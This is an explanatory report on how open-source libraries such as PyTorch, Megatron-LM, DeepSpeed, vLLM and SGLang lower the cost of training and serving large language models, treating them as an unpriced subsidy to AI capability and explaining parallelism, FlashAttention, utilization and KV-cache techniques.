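# Open-source AI training and inference libraries as an unpriced subsidy to AI capability

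## What the libraries are and how they act as a subsidy

Open-source AI libraries are software that developers use to train AI models and to run the trained models. "Open source" means that the authors publish the code under a license that lets anyone use, change and share it for free. Most researchers, for example, write their models in the PyTorch framework. Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed spread the training of a large model over many chips, and vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp run models after training. Companies, university groups and volunteers write this software, and nearly everyone who builds AI uses some of it.

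Developers trying to catch up with the leading laboratories also use open-source libraries, and nobody tracks how much the libraries help them. Some people who worry about the pace of AI see this as a reason to stop contributing. Others think safety research outside the big companies would be impossible without the libraries.

### The stack, from the chip upward

A large language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them with an input. Running the model takes an enormous amount of multiplication. Training it means repeating that process many times, each time adjusting the parameters slightly to improve the output. Both are done on graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips, with several layers of software between the recipe and the chip.

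The lowest layer is the chip maker's toolkit, which is often proprietary. The software listed in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) is typical. vLLM, PyTorch and the kernel tools have open-source licenses, but NVIDIA's CUDA toolkit, which they use to run on NVIDIA's chips, is proprietary. AMD's equivalent, ROCm, is open source.

The layer above the toolkit consists of kernels, small programs that each perform one operation directly on the chip. One such operation is attention, the step in which a model works out which earlier words matter for the next one. Two kernels can compute the same thing at very different speeds, and writing a fast one takes a specialist. Developers who use an existing open-source kernel avoid that work and can sometimes choose among several. The Korean company Motif Technologies, for example, needed a kernel for multiplying many small matrices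 of 8-bit numbers when it trained a model with 314 billion parameters. According to its paper *Motif 3* (2026), the team considered several open-source kernels and chose DeepGEMM, published by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, because it ran fastest at their scale. Switching to a faster kernel can also take little effort. *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) describes a tool that swaps the best validated kernel into SGLang or vLLM with no change to the code.

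With a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, a researcher describes a model in ordinary Python, and the framework calls the right kernels in the right order. Training also requires the derivative of the model's error with respect to every parameter, which the framework computes automatically from the description. Without the framework, each team would have to work out and debug those derivatives for every new design.

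A framework alone is not enough to train a large model, because the model does not fit on one chip. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes at two bytes each, and training needs more memory for its working data. Training libraries split such a model over many chips and coordinate them. NVIDIA's library, Megatron Core, is built on PyTorch. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (NVIDIA, 2026) reports that companies and academics have used it for models with up to trillions of parameters, on clusters of up to thousands of GPUs. DeepSpeed does similar work. Without a training library, a developer would have to write code to split the model, pass data between chips and recover from hardware failures. NVIDIA found that in designs like DeepSeek-V3's, unoptimized communication between chips can take up to 60% of the training time.

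Reinforcement-learning libraries came later. After a model has learned from text, developers improve it by letting it attempt problems, scoring the attempts, and training it to produce more of what scored well. This requires software for training and software for generating text quickly, working together. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (Chikhi, Zuin and colleagues, 2026) describes three popular libraries that connect the two, which saves users from writing that code themselves. All three rely on other free software for the training and generation. The library slime uses Megatron-LM and SGLang, OpenRLHF uses DeepSpeed and vLLM, and verl supports several options for each. The developers of the Chinese model GLM-5 used slime for this stage (*GLM-5*, 2026), and a different team adapted it for the model in *Rufus-Air* (2026), still using Megatron-LM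 and SGLang.

Inference engines run a finished model for many users at once. PyTorch can run a model too, but *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) notes that general frameworks have to support a broad range of hardware and model designs and do not specifically optimize the word-by-word generation that language models do. An engine adds that optimization and the code for serving many requests together. SGLang first appeared in January 2024 and reached version 1.0 on December 4, 2026, according to LMSYS's *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026). Its main rival is vLLM. Majidi, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Efficient LLM Serving*, searched GitHub for Python projects that use any of five serving frameworks and found that vLLM was both the most popular and the most widely adopted. The search covered only public code, so what companies run in private could differ. llama.cpp is popular with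 people who run models on their own computers.

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, counted 200 inference engines as of January 2026, under a broad definition that includes commercial hosting platforms and routing services. Of the 121 that users can install on their own machines, 120 were open source. But 43 of those 121 had had no changes to their main code in six months, which Pape and colleagues attribute to the work exceeding what individual developers can keep up with. A single version of vLLM, *Release v0.28.0*, contains 584 changes from 270 contributors. A follower therefore gets the work of a very large team for free, and would need such a team to keep a private copy from quickly becoming outdated.

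Motif's model shows how much of the work free libraries can cover, because the company documented nearly every layer. Besides DeepGEMM, it used FlashAttention-4 for attention, a training stack based on the PyTorch library TorchTitan, NVIDIA's NeMo RL for reinforcement learning, vLLM or SGLang to generate the attempts, and Ray to coordinate the machines. Motif's engineers still had to extend the attention kernel to output a number that their training method needed, change how PyTorch's code schedules traffic between chips, write new kernels for an unusual component they had designed, and connect TorchTitan to NeMo RL. Much of this work arose because the model departed from common designs, so a team copying an existing architecture would have had less to do. Motif then published reference versions of its training optimizations, which leaves the next developer with less to write.

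### Libraries and open-weight models

Libraries are distinct from open-weight models, though people often discuss them together and can easily confuse them. An open-weight model has trained parameters that its developer publishes, so anyone can download and run it. Those parameters hold what the model learned through expensive training. A library holds none of that learning, so vLLM cannot answer a question without a model, though a model file is just as useless without software to run it. In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) call published weights on their own "inert" and add that weights need costly chips to run, whereas an ordinary software library can often run on a common computer's processor.

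Inference engines and the models they run make each other more valuable. In the three weeks after DeepSeek released its model V4.1 Flash in the autumn of 2026, vLLM's developers raised the engine's throughput with that model 5.3-fold on a test called AgentX, at a fixed speed per user (Simpson, 2026). The same chips could then do about five times as much with the same model. *Building the Open Intelligence Layer*, the source of the figure, is a progress update from the PyTorch Foundation, which hosts vLLM, PyTorch and DeepSpeed. A strong new model also gives contributors a reason to work on an engine. The vLLM release with 270 contributors centered on speeding up one such model, Kimi-K3.

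Publishing a model gives away only that model, while improving a library helps with every later model that runs on it, including closed models whose owners never publish anything. Tan and colleagues complain that contributors think they are building shared infrastructure, while much of the value of their tools goes to the large firms that train closed models. If this complaint is right, the libraries help the leading developers as well as those behind them.

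### Public goods, externalities and subsidies

Suppose company A pays an engineer $100,000 to write a kernel that lets each chip process 20% more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and publishes it. Company B, which spends $1.2 million a year on chips to serve its own model, can use the kernel to do the same work for $1 million.

The kernel is a public good in the economic sense. It is non-rivalrous, because B's use of it doesn't leave less for A, and non-excludable, because the license gives A no way to keep B out. B also receives a subsidy, because it gains $200,000 a year from work that A paid for. The effect on B's costs is the same whether a government or a company pays, and A may have had sound commercial reasons for sharing the kernel.

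Suppose that B spends the savings on training a stronger model, which arrives six months earlier than it otherwise would have. B's customers get a better product sooner, a rival loses business, and perhaps a fraudster gets a better tool. These effects are externalities, meaning that they fall on people outside the transaction and that neither side had to take them into account.

"Unpriced" therefore has two meanings here. B pays nothing for the library, and nobody records the library's effect on AI capability. A's budget doesn't include the six months, B has no reason to report them, and no public body adds up such effects across thousands of users and hundreds of releases. Even a paid library could be unpriced in the second sense, because a license fee would cover A's costs but not account for the harm to the fraudster's victims.

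Cheaper training and serving can lead to new capabilities sooner or give more developers access to existing ones. A kernel that helps every laboratory equally may speed up the whole field without helping any laboratory catch up.

None of this settles whether the subsidy is bad. Externalities can be good or bad, and so can the activities that subsidies encourage. People subsidize both vaccination and coal. An inference engine that makes models cheaper to run lowers the cost of both safety experiments and scams. Some side effects are not obviously good or bad. Pape and colleagues ran the same small reasoning model on different engines and found that its vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat its safeguards shifted by 8.9 percentage points with the choice of engine alone. People who pick an engine for its speed probably don't intend to change the model's safety.

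### Follower lag and infrastructure lag

Two lags can help measure the size of the subsidy. Follower lag is how long a follower takes to reach a level of capability after the leading developers do. Infrastructure lag is how long free software takes to match a level of system efficiency after a developer reaches it privately.

Infrastructure lag can be very short. Simpson reports that, within weeks of the release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, vLLM ran the model on a full rack of NVIDIA chips at within 6% of the text generation speed of DeepSeek's own engine. However, this result covers one model on one type of machine, and DeepSeek is unusually open and has published some of its best kernels. The gap may well be larger for a laboratory that keeps its engineering secret, and outsiders cannot easily check.

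A short infrastructure lag does not imply a short follower lag, because a follower also needs chips, data and people who know what to try. Suppose a follower would need four months to write its own training software, and a free library cuts this to one. If only the software is holding up the project, the follower gains three months. If the follower has to wait six months for chips anyway and could write the software in the meantime, the library saves it money but no time. If the leader uses the same library, it may speed up too, so the follower could reach a given capability sooner but remain just as far behind.

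### The 2022 study

The closest thing to a founding study of the subject is Max Langenkamp's master's thesis at MIT, written in Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group and partly in collaboration with Daniel Yue of Harvard Business School. The conference paper from this research is *How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI* (Langenkamp and Yue, 2022). Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell's summary for the Effective Altruism Forum says the research is based on interviews with 23 people who work with machine learning, all of whom called open-source tools crucial to their work.

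They identified three effects from the interviews. The first is standardization. In 2016 several frameworks had large shares of the field, but by June 2022 PyTorch alone accounted for 62% of the public code that accompanied research papers. The second is easier experimentation. Researchers spent fewer hours debugging and could more easily express ideas that were awkward in the older tools. PyTorch let them write a model as ordinary step-by-step code, and some designs, such as networks shaped like the tree of a sentence's grammar, became practical to think about. The third is the growth of communities around the tools, where users become contributors, answer each other's questions and sometimes get hired by the project's sponsor.

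Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell also argue that existing accounts of AI progress had left this software out. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, for instance, had listed computing power, talent, data, insight and money as the plausible key inputs. Economists often put such inputs into a Cobb-Douglas production function, which in its simplest form reads

Y = A · K^α · L^β

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labor, A is overall productivity, and the exponents show how strongly output responds to each input. The trouble, they say, is that the formula treats the inputs as independent of one another. Software is tangled up with the rest. The same thousand chips do more training under a better library, and the same researcher tries more ideas, so a tally of chips and researchers either misses the gain or credits it to something else. They prefer a Wardley map, a diagram in which each capability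 hangs from the ones it needs: a model depends on a framework, the framework on a compiler, and so on down to the chip. That is a better picture of who relies on what, but it has no quantities in it, so it cannot say how many months a library is worth.

In the thesis version of *How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI*, Langenkamp (2022) estimates that each dollar invested in this software corresponds to at least $100 of economic value worldwide, and puts the total value at $30 billion in 2022. Those figures imply a total investment of no more than about $300 million. Even if the estimate is right, it measures the value created, not how much sooner any capability arrived or who got it.

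The study draws on 23 interviews, which can show how the software matters to its users but can't measure the size of the effect. It also predates vLLM and SGLang, although Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell predicted more tooling for large pretrained models, including software to serve them. They complained that open-source software was neglected, and Brookings' *How open source software shapes AI policy* likewise finds it "largely absent" from debates on AI policy, even though it affects nearly every issue in them.

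Anyone who wants to fill that gap has to find out who pays for the libraries and how much of the follower lag they remove. Without those answers, no one can say much about who should contribute to the libraries, a question that divides people concerned with AI safety.

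## How training libraries spread one model over thousands of chips

Training a model takes far more memory than storing it. In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) counted the bytes for the usual method, in which the chip does most of its arithmetic with 16-bit numbers and an algorithm called Adam adjusts the parameters. Each parameter takes 2 bytes, and its gradient (the derivative that determines the adjustment) takes another 2. Adam also needs a more precise copy of the parameter and two running statistics of its past gradients, at 4 bytes each, which brings the total to 16 bytes per parameter.

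A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.1 terabytes of memory before it processes any text. An NVIDIA H100 has 80 gigabytes, so holding that much takes at least 14 of them. Processing text produces intermediate results, called activations, which also need memory. Training libraries offer several ways to divide all this among chips, and each adds communication, idle time or repeated arithmetic.

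### Data parallelism and sharding

In data parallelism, every chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes different text. The chips then average their gradients so every copy gets the same update. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this averaging moves about 280 gigabytes through each chip at every step. Data parallelism also requires the whole model to fit on one chip. In 2019, Rajbhandari and colleagues found that training this way on 32-gigabyte chips ran out of memory above 1.4 billion parameters.

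They noticed that most of that memory held duplicates. If 64 chips train together, they store 64 identical sets of Adam's numbers, and one set would be enough. ZeRO removes the duplicates by sharding, which means giving each chip a different slice to look after. It does so in three stages. Their formulas give these figures for a 70-billion-parameter model on 64 chips:

| Method | Sharded | Memory per chip | Data moved per chip and step |
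|---|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism | Nothing | 1,120 GB | 280 GB |
| ZeRO stage 1 | Adam's numbers | 293 GB | 280 GB |
| ZeRO stage 2 | Adam's numbers, gradients | 155 GB | 280 GB |
| ZeRO stage 3 | Adam's numbers, gradients, parameters | 17.5 GB | 420 GB |

ZeRO's stages 1 and 2 add no traffic, because averaging gradients already takes two exchanges. In the first, each chip receives the summed gradients for its own slice, and in the second, it sends its results to all the other chips. ZeRO updates the parameters between the two. Stage 3 adds 50% more traffic, because no chip holds the whole model and the chips have to collect the parameters twice per training step. It also still needs many chips, because with only eight, each would need 140 gigabytes of memory according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), more than an H100 has.

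Microsoft released ZeRO in its DeepSpeed library. PyTorch 1.11 then added a similar feature, Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP), which PyTorch's developers said borrowed heavily from an earlier library, FairScale. *PyTorch FSDP* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. FSDP divides the model into units of a few layers. Before a unit runs, each chip collects the missing slices of the unit's parameters from the other chips, does the calculation on its own text and discards the slices. On the way back through the model, the chips collect the parameters a second time, compute the gradients and send each slice of the gradients to the chip that stores the matching parameters. A chip needs room only for its own slice of the model and the largest complete unit, and it can fetch the next unit while it works on the current one.

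Zhao and colleagues at Meta wrote that large-scale training had stayed confined to "a small group of advanced users and industry leaders", and they presented FSDP as a way to open it to more people. A user can wrap an existing PyTorch model in FSDP and leave most of the model's code unchanged.

FSDP2 is the version in use now. Ohio Supercomputer Center's *HOWTO* lists the original as deprecated from PyTorch 2.11 onward, and PyTorch has since reached 2.15. FSDP2 shards each parameter array separately, while the original joined many together. This makes FSDP2 easier to combine with other ways of splitting a model, and *TorchTitan* (2024) reports that it also used 7% less memory than the original on a model with 7 billion parameters.

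FSDP2 still wastes some time. *The Endgame of FSDP Communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "workhorse paradigm" for training large models, but reports that rearranging data between the layouts used for communication and calculation took 6.4% of each step on a 70-billion-parameter model. The paper's replacement for the communication code cut step time by up to 27.1% on 64 chips. The gain was much smaller when each chip had more text to process: 3.1% for the same model at 32,000 tokens per chip. Compared with a newer communication option already in PyTorch, the gain never exceeded 6.0%. A specialist team can therefore beat the free default, sometimes by a lot, but most of that improvement was already available for free to users who knew to turn on the newer option.

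### Splitting layers, stages and experts

Sharding becomes less efficient as the number of chips grows, because each chip has less text to process between rounds of communication. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, measured this on a 175-billion-parameter model, keeping the amount of text per step fixed. With ZeRO stage 3, speed fell from 144 trillion operations per second (teraFLOP/s) per chip on 384 chips to 44 on 1,536. With the methods in Megatron-LM, it fell only from 153 to 141. They estimated that training on 300 billion tokens with 1,536 chips would take 74 days with ZeRO and 23 with Megatron-LM, so the choice of free software could make a threefold difference to the length of a run. Most of the team worked at NVIDIA, which develops Megatron-LM, and they acknowledged that ZeRO might do better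 in combination with their methods.

Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism splits the multiplications inside a layer. One part of each layer multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies a simple function f to every number in the result, and multiplies that by a matrix B. Two chips can share the work if they split A by columns and B by rows:

f(XA)B = f(XA₁)B₁ + f(XA₂)B₂

Each chip calculates one of the two terms on its own, and then the chips add the terms together. This works because f acts on each number separately. Attention splits in a similar way because it consists of several independent "heads".

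The drawback of tensor parallelism is that the chips have to add up their results four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, and they often have to wait for the sum before they can continue. If a layer 8,192 numbers wide is split over eight chips and processes a text of 8,192 tokens, each chip moves about 940 megabytes for that layer, according to a formula from Narayanan and colleagues. They therefore recommend using tensor parallelism only among chips in the same server, where the links are fastest.

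Pipeline parallelism requires much less communication. Each group of chips gets a run of consecutive layers and passes only its final output to the next group, about 134 megabytes in the same example. The problem is idle time, since the last group must wait for the text to pass through all the others. Libraries reduce the wait by cutting each batch into small pieces and feeding them in one by one. With p groups and m pieces, the idle time is (p − 1)/m of the useful time, or about 11% for 8 groups and 64 pieces. Narayanan and colleagues could halve the idle time by giving each chip two separate runs of layers, but this doubled the traffic.

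"Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM" describes combining all three methods to run a model with a trillion parameters on 3,072 A100 chips. The eight chips in each server shared the work of a layer, 64 servers formed a pipeline, and six such pipelines processed different text. The best combination depends on the model and the network, and in the paper's tests a poor choice could halve the speed.

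Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which needs another kind of split. Each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for every token. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 685 billion parameters for any one token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the model takes about 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters every time. The chips must still hold all the experts in memory, because the next token may need any of them.

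Expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips. At every expert layer, tokens travel to the chips that hold their experts and the results travel back. This traffic takes time, and *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* describes other losses. Small experts mean small multiplications, which leave much of a chip unused, and popular experts keep some chips busy while others wait. Matrix multiplication accounts for about 70% of the running time of a 405-billion-parameter Llama model but less than half of DeepSeek-V3's. The current Megatron Core can split the attention layers across chips one way and the expert layers another. It also sends some data while the chips calculate with the rest, which keeps much of the traffic from adding delay.

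### Recomputation and FlashAttention

Activations have to stay in memory until the library has used them to calculate the gradients. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, give the requirement for one layer, in bytes, as

sbh(34 + 5as/h)

where s is the length of the text in tokens, b the number of texts, h the width of the layer and a the number of attention heads. For GPT-3, a single text of 2,048 tokens comes to 2.9 gigabytes per layer, or about 275 gigabytes over its 96 layers. The second term comes from attention and grows with the square of the text's length, because attention compares every token with the others.

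The standard remedy is to store only each layer's input and recalculate the rest when needed. This cuts GPT-3's 275 gigabytes of activations to about 5, but it made training 30–40% slower in Korthikanti and colleagues' runs. They instead recalculated only the attention steps, which produce 70% of GPT-3's activations but add only 2.7% to the arithmetic when repeated. Together with a better way of splitting the remaining activations, this made a 530-billion-parameter model train 29% faster on 2,240 A100s. NVIDIA added the method to Megatron-LM, so other developers could use it without having to develop it themselves.

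FlashAttention, a kernel that Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, goes further by changing how the chip computes attention. For a text of 8,192 tokens, each attention head computes a score for every pair of tokens, or 67 million scores. A simple program writes these scores to the chip's main memory, reads them back to turn them into weights, then writes the weights out and reads them again to average the tokens' values. The arithmetic is quick, so the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory.

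FlashAttention never writes out the table. It loads a block of tokens into a small, very fast memory next to the arithmetic units, calculates the scores for that block, adds them to a running result and moves on. The difficulty is that each weight is the exponential of a score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens, and nobody knows that sum until the last block. So the kernel keeps three things for each token: the largest score so far (m), the running sum (ℓ) and the running weighted total of the values (o). When a new block arrives with scores xⱼ and values vⱼ, it updates them:

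m′ = max(m, largest xⱼ)

ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) ℓ + Σ e^(xⱼ − m′)

o′ = e^(m − m′) o + Σ e^(xⱼ − m′) vⱼ

After the last block, o/ℓ equals the simple program's answer, apart from rounding. The kernel recalculates the scores in the backward pass, so it does more arithmetic but still finishes sooner. It also eliminates the activation memory that grows with the square of the sequence length.

FlashAttention does not change the answer, so a developer can switch to it without redesigning or retraining the model. The same idea works for other operations. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* describes a kernel for that model's unusual form of attention that cuts the trips to main memory from five to two and runs more than ten times as fast as a simple PyTorch version.

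### Utilization

The usual measure of how well all this works is utilization, or MFU (model FLOPs utilization). *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) defines it as the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations:

MFU = (operations the model needs per token × tokens per second) / (peak operations per second of all chips)

Training a model takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, 2 in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass, plus some for attention. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters that the token uses count. Repeated calculations do not count, but some older utilization figures include them and are therefore too high. Narayanan and colleagues reported 52% of peak for their trillion-parameter model with recomputation included. Without it, the figure would be about 39%.

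Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion). An H100 has a peak of 989 teraFLOP/s, so the job takes about 4.4 million chip-hours at 40% utilization and 8.8 million at 20%. If a chip costs $2 an hour, the higher utilization saves about $9 million. With 8,000 chips, it also shortens the run from 46 days to 23.

Both percentages are realistic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives more than 40% as a rule of thumb, and Korthikanti and colleagues reached 54.2% in their 530-billion-parameter test. NVIDIA's engineers report 1,233 teraFLOP/s per chip for DeepSeek-V3 with Megatron Core on the newer GB300. That is about 49% of the peak if the peak is 2,500 teraFLOP/s, the value *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) uses for chips in a 72-chip rack. But these benchmarks come from NVIDIA, which makes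 both the chips and the library.

Developers have reported lower utilization in their own runs than NVIDIA has in its benchmarks. The American company Reflection released Beam, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives utilization on NVIDIA's B300 chips as 21% during steady pretraining and 18% including restarts. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports median utilization of 19–21% for much smaller Turkish models, trained on up to 400 H100s with software based on Megatron Core. Using NVIDIA's free library is therefore not enough to match the company's benchmark results.

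The comparison is also limited because sparse models like Beam are harder to run efficiently than the dense ones in the older tests. A fast chip can also do more work at a small share of its peak than a slow chip does at a large share. Assuming the same peak of 2,500 teraFLOP/s, Beam's 21% is about three times as much useful work per chip as the 54.2% that Korthikanti and colleagues got from an A100. Low-precision training complicates the comparison further. Chips can handle 8-bit and 4-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones, but *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* still divides by the 16-bit peak, so its percentages measure effective speed rather than how busy the chip's 4-bit circuits are.

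### Reinforcement-learning libraries

Reinforcement learning needs both a training library and an inference engine, because the model has to write its own training material. A training library processes finished text quickly because it can handle all the tokens at once, but it is slow at writing new text. An inference engine writes quickly, but it cannot improve the model because it doesn't compute gradients or store the Adam optimizer's state.

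Libraries such as TRL, verl, slime and Miles connect an inference engine to training software. In each round, the engine generates the model's attempts, which are scored and used for training, and the library then copies the new parameters back into the engine. Hugging Face's TRL can use vLLM to generate attempts and DeepSpeed or FSDP to train, while slime and Miles both combine SGLang with Megatron-LM.

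The connection is hard to get right because the two programs use different kernels and round numbers differently, so they give slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training formula assumes that the attempts came from the model it is adjusting, and a mismatch can push the training off course. In a mixture-of-experts model, a rounding difference may even send a token to another expert, so Miles records which experts the engine used and uses the same ones in training. When LMSYS's team tested Miles on the 285-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-V4, the two programs' probabilities still differed by around 2% per token at the first step, but the scores rose steadily. The team's settings for avoiding random numerical spikes reduced throughput by 10–15%. A team that wrote its own connection would probably meet the same problems, and might take a while to work out why its model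 was not improving.

This stage can now use more computing power than the pretraining before it. Reflection used 10,500 GB300 chips over four weeks to generate more than 100 million attempts for Beam. If all the chips ran throughout, that is about 7 million chip-hours. Beam's pretraining would have taken roughly 2 million, at 18% utilization and the same assumed peak. A follower copying this kind of training therefore gains at least as much from a fast free inference engine as from a fast training library.

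### What the libraries do not supply

Training libraries don't include the trillions of tokens that a model learns from. The *Beam Model Technical Report* devotes about a dozen pages to choosing and cleaning the pretraining data, including separate work on web pages, code and scientific documents, and about two to parallelism, kernels and numerical precision. Page counts are a crude guide to effort, but they suggest where Reflection thought it had something of its own to explain.

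Libraries offer many settings, and the defaults may not suit a given model or cluster. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives a training speed with standard FSDP2 of 5,500 tokens per second, apparently per chip, on 16 servers but only 4,267 on 60. Switching to hybrid sharding, in which each group of ten servers holds a complete copy of the model, raised the speed to 5,400. TorchTitan already included this option, but someone had to find the cause of the slowdown and choose a group size. For popular models, the libraries' developers do some of this work. NVIDIA's Megatron Core report, for example, includes a tuned configuration for DeepSeek-V3.

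Someone also has to run the cluster. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that a job can run two to three times slower if the scheduler places it on badly connected chips. Chips also fail, and Beam's drop from 21% to 18% means that restarts cut Reflection's pretraining speed by about a seventh. A library can save and reload the state of a run, but engineers still have to find the broken part, keep spare machines ready and decide which saved state to restart from.

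Experience of failed runs may be the hardest of these to get from outside, since developers mostly publish the recipe that worked. A learning rate slightly too high, or a bad batch of data, can spoil a run after weeks of apparently normal progress. Repeating the whole run once for the 70-billion-parameter model in the example would use another 4.4 million chip-hours, as many as the better software had saved.

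## How inference engines lower the cost of running a model

A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference every time someone uses the model. Inference engines lower the cost of inference mainly by keeping chips busy, since a chip that serves one user at a time spends almost all its time waiting for data.

### Prefill and decode

An engine answers a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it runs the whole prompt through the model. It already has every token, so it can process thousands in parallel, much as in training. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory again, and they use each one for only a multiplication and an addition.

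GLM-5, a mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion parameters, shows how much longer a server can spend reading memory than doing arithmetic. *InferenceX Articles*, from the AI hardware research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the parameters needed for each token at about 42 gigabytes, at 8 bits each. A server with eight H200 chips reads 38.4 terabytes per second from memory, so reading those parameters takes at least 1.1 milliseconds per token. The arithmetic, about 84 billion operations, would take roughly 0.01 milliseconds at the chips' 16-bit peak speed. With a single user, the arithmetic units are therefore idle about 99% of the time, and memory bandwidth limits the server to about 900 tokens per second. For this reason, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and the links between chips as well as by arithmetic speed.

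Serving many users together gets around this, because one reading of the parameters then produces a token for each of them. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 FP8 on GLM-5* reports that when GLM-5 ran on eight H200s with SGLang, each chip processed 348 tokens per second with 4 requests at a time and 852 with 32, with no further gain at 64. But going from 4 requests to 32 slowed each user's answer from 84 tokens per second to 25. Every operator has to trade throughput against speed per user, so a throughput figure means little unless the speed per user is given too.

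### The key-value cache

Attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating old calculations, the engine stores two vectors for every token in every layer: a key, which later tokens are matched against, and a value, which holds the information they take from it. This store is the key-value cache, or KV cache. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, the paper that introduced vLLM, worked out its size for OPT-13B, an older model with 13 billion parameters:

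2 vectors × 5,120 numbers × 40 layers × 2 bytes = 800 kilobytes per token

A request of 2,048 tokens, the longest OPT can handle, needs 1.6 gigabytes of cache. On an A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory, the parameters take up about 26 and leave about 12 for the cache, enough for seven such requests. Cache size therefore limits how many users can share a batch.

Requests have since become much longer. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a 2026 test, based on recordings of coding agents, in which the median request to DeepSeek V4 Pro had 88,000 tokens. At OPT's 800 kilobytes per token, that would fill about 70 gigabytes. Newer models avoid this by storing less. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, for example, compresses the keys and values into a smaller shared form.

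### Batching, paging and prefix reuse

The simplest way to batch requests is to start a group together and wait until all of them finish. If one answer has 50 tokens and another has 1,000, the short one's place stays empty for 950 steps while new requests wait. Continuous batching avoids this waste by replacing finished requests with new ones after every step. Kwon and colleagues built on earlier systems that did this.

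Kwon and colleagues' own contribution, PagedAttention, reduced wasted memory. Earlier engines gave each request one continuous block of memory, big enough for the longest answer it might produce. A request that stopped after 200 tokens could still reserve space for 2,048. In their tests of these engines, only 20.4% to 38.2% of the cache memory held actual tokens.

PagedAttention divides the memory into small blocks, a technique borrowed from operating systems. The engine gives a request a new block only when the last one is full, and keeps a table of where each request's blocks are. With blocks of 16 tokens, a request wastes at most 15 places. Several answers to the same prompt can also share the blocks that hold the prompt. In the 2023 tests, vLLM achieved two to four times the throughput of the best existing systems at the same latency, with larger gains for longer texts and larger models.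 Those comparisons are now dated, and an operator who runs vLLM already has this gain.

Engines can also avoid repeating prefill. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's instructions to its chatbot or the conversation so far. SGLang's method, RadixAttention, keeps the KV cache of earlier requests in a tree, where texts share a branch until they differ. The engine follows the branch that matches a new request and runs prefill only on the request's remaining text. The match has to start at the first token, because a token's keys and values depend on everything before it. vLLM also reuses the KV cache for shared prefixes.

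Reusing prompt tokens already held in memory saves the most work with agents, which resend their whole session to the model at every step. In the AgentX tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a server with B300 chips had 91% of the prompt tokens already in the chips' memory. A B200 server, which has less memory, had 73% there and almost another 20% in the server's ordinary memory.

Poor routing can eliminate much of this saving. Quilici and colleagues describe a setup for another model, MiniMax M3, in which each chip kept its own part of the cache and requests often went to the wrong chip. The engine reused only 28.8% of the prompt tokens when it could have reused 96.0%. If a 300,000-token session landed on the wrong chip, the engine had to process it again from the beginning.

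### Quantization and speculative decoding

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, so the chips read less data from memory at every step, with little effect on the answers. Storing GLM-5 at 4 bits instead of 8 cuts the data read per token from about 42 gigabytes to 21, which doubles the maximum speed that memory bandwidth allows. NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, gives every group of 16 numbers its own scale, so a few large values don't ruin the precision of all the small ones.

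SGLang's developers report in LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* that 8-bit attention ran 1.8 times as fast as 16-bit attention and that 4-bit matrix multiplication ran up to 1.9 times as fast as 8-bit, with only tiny changes in accuracy. Storing numbers in fewer bits also leaves more memory for the cache, which allows larger batches. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) likewise found in *InferenceX v2* that DeepSeek R1 scored only slightly lower at 4 bits than at 8, but they used easy math problems and warned that a harder test might show a larger difference.

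Speculative decoding uses the idle arithmetic units. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass, as if they were a short prompt. The engine keeps the predictions before the first wrong one and adds one token from the large model. If the draft model predicts three tokens and the first two are right, a single pass produces three tokens instead of one. The quality of the answer should not suffer, because the large model checks every predicted token before the engine accepts it. Some models have the drafting built in, which developers call multi-token prediction (MTP).

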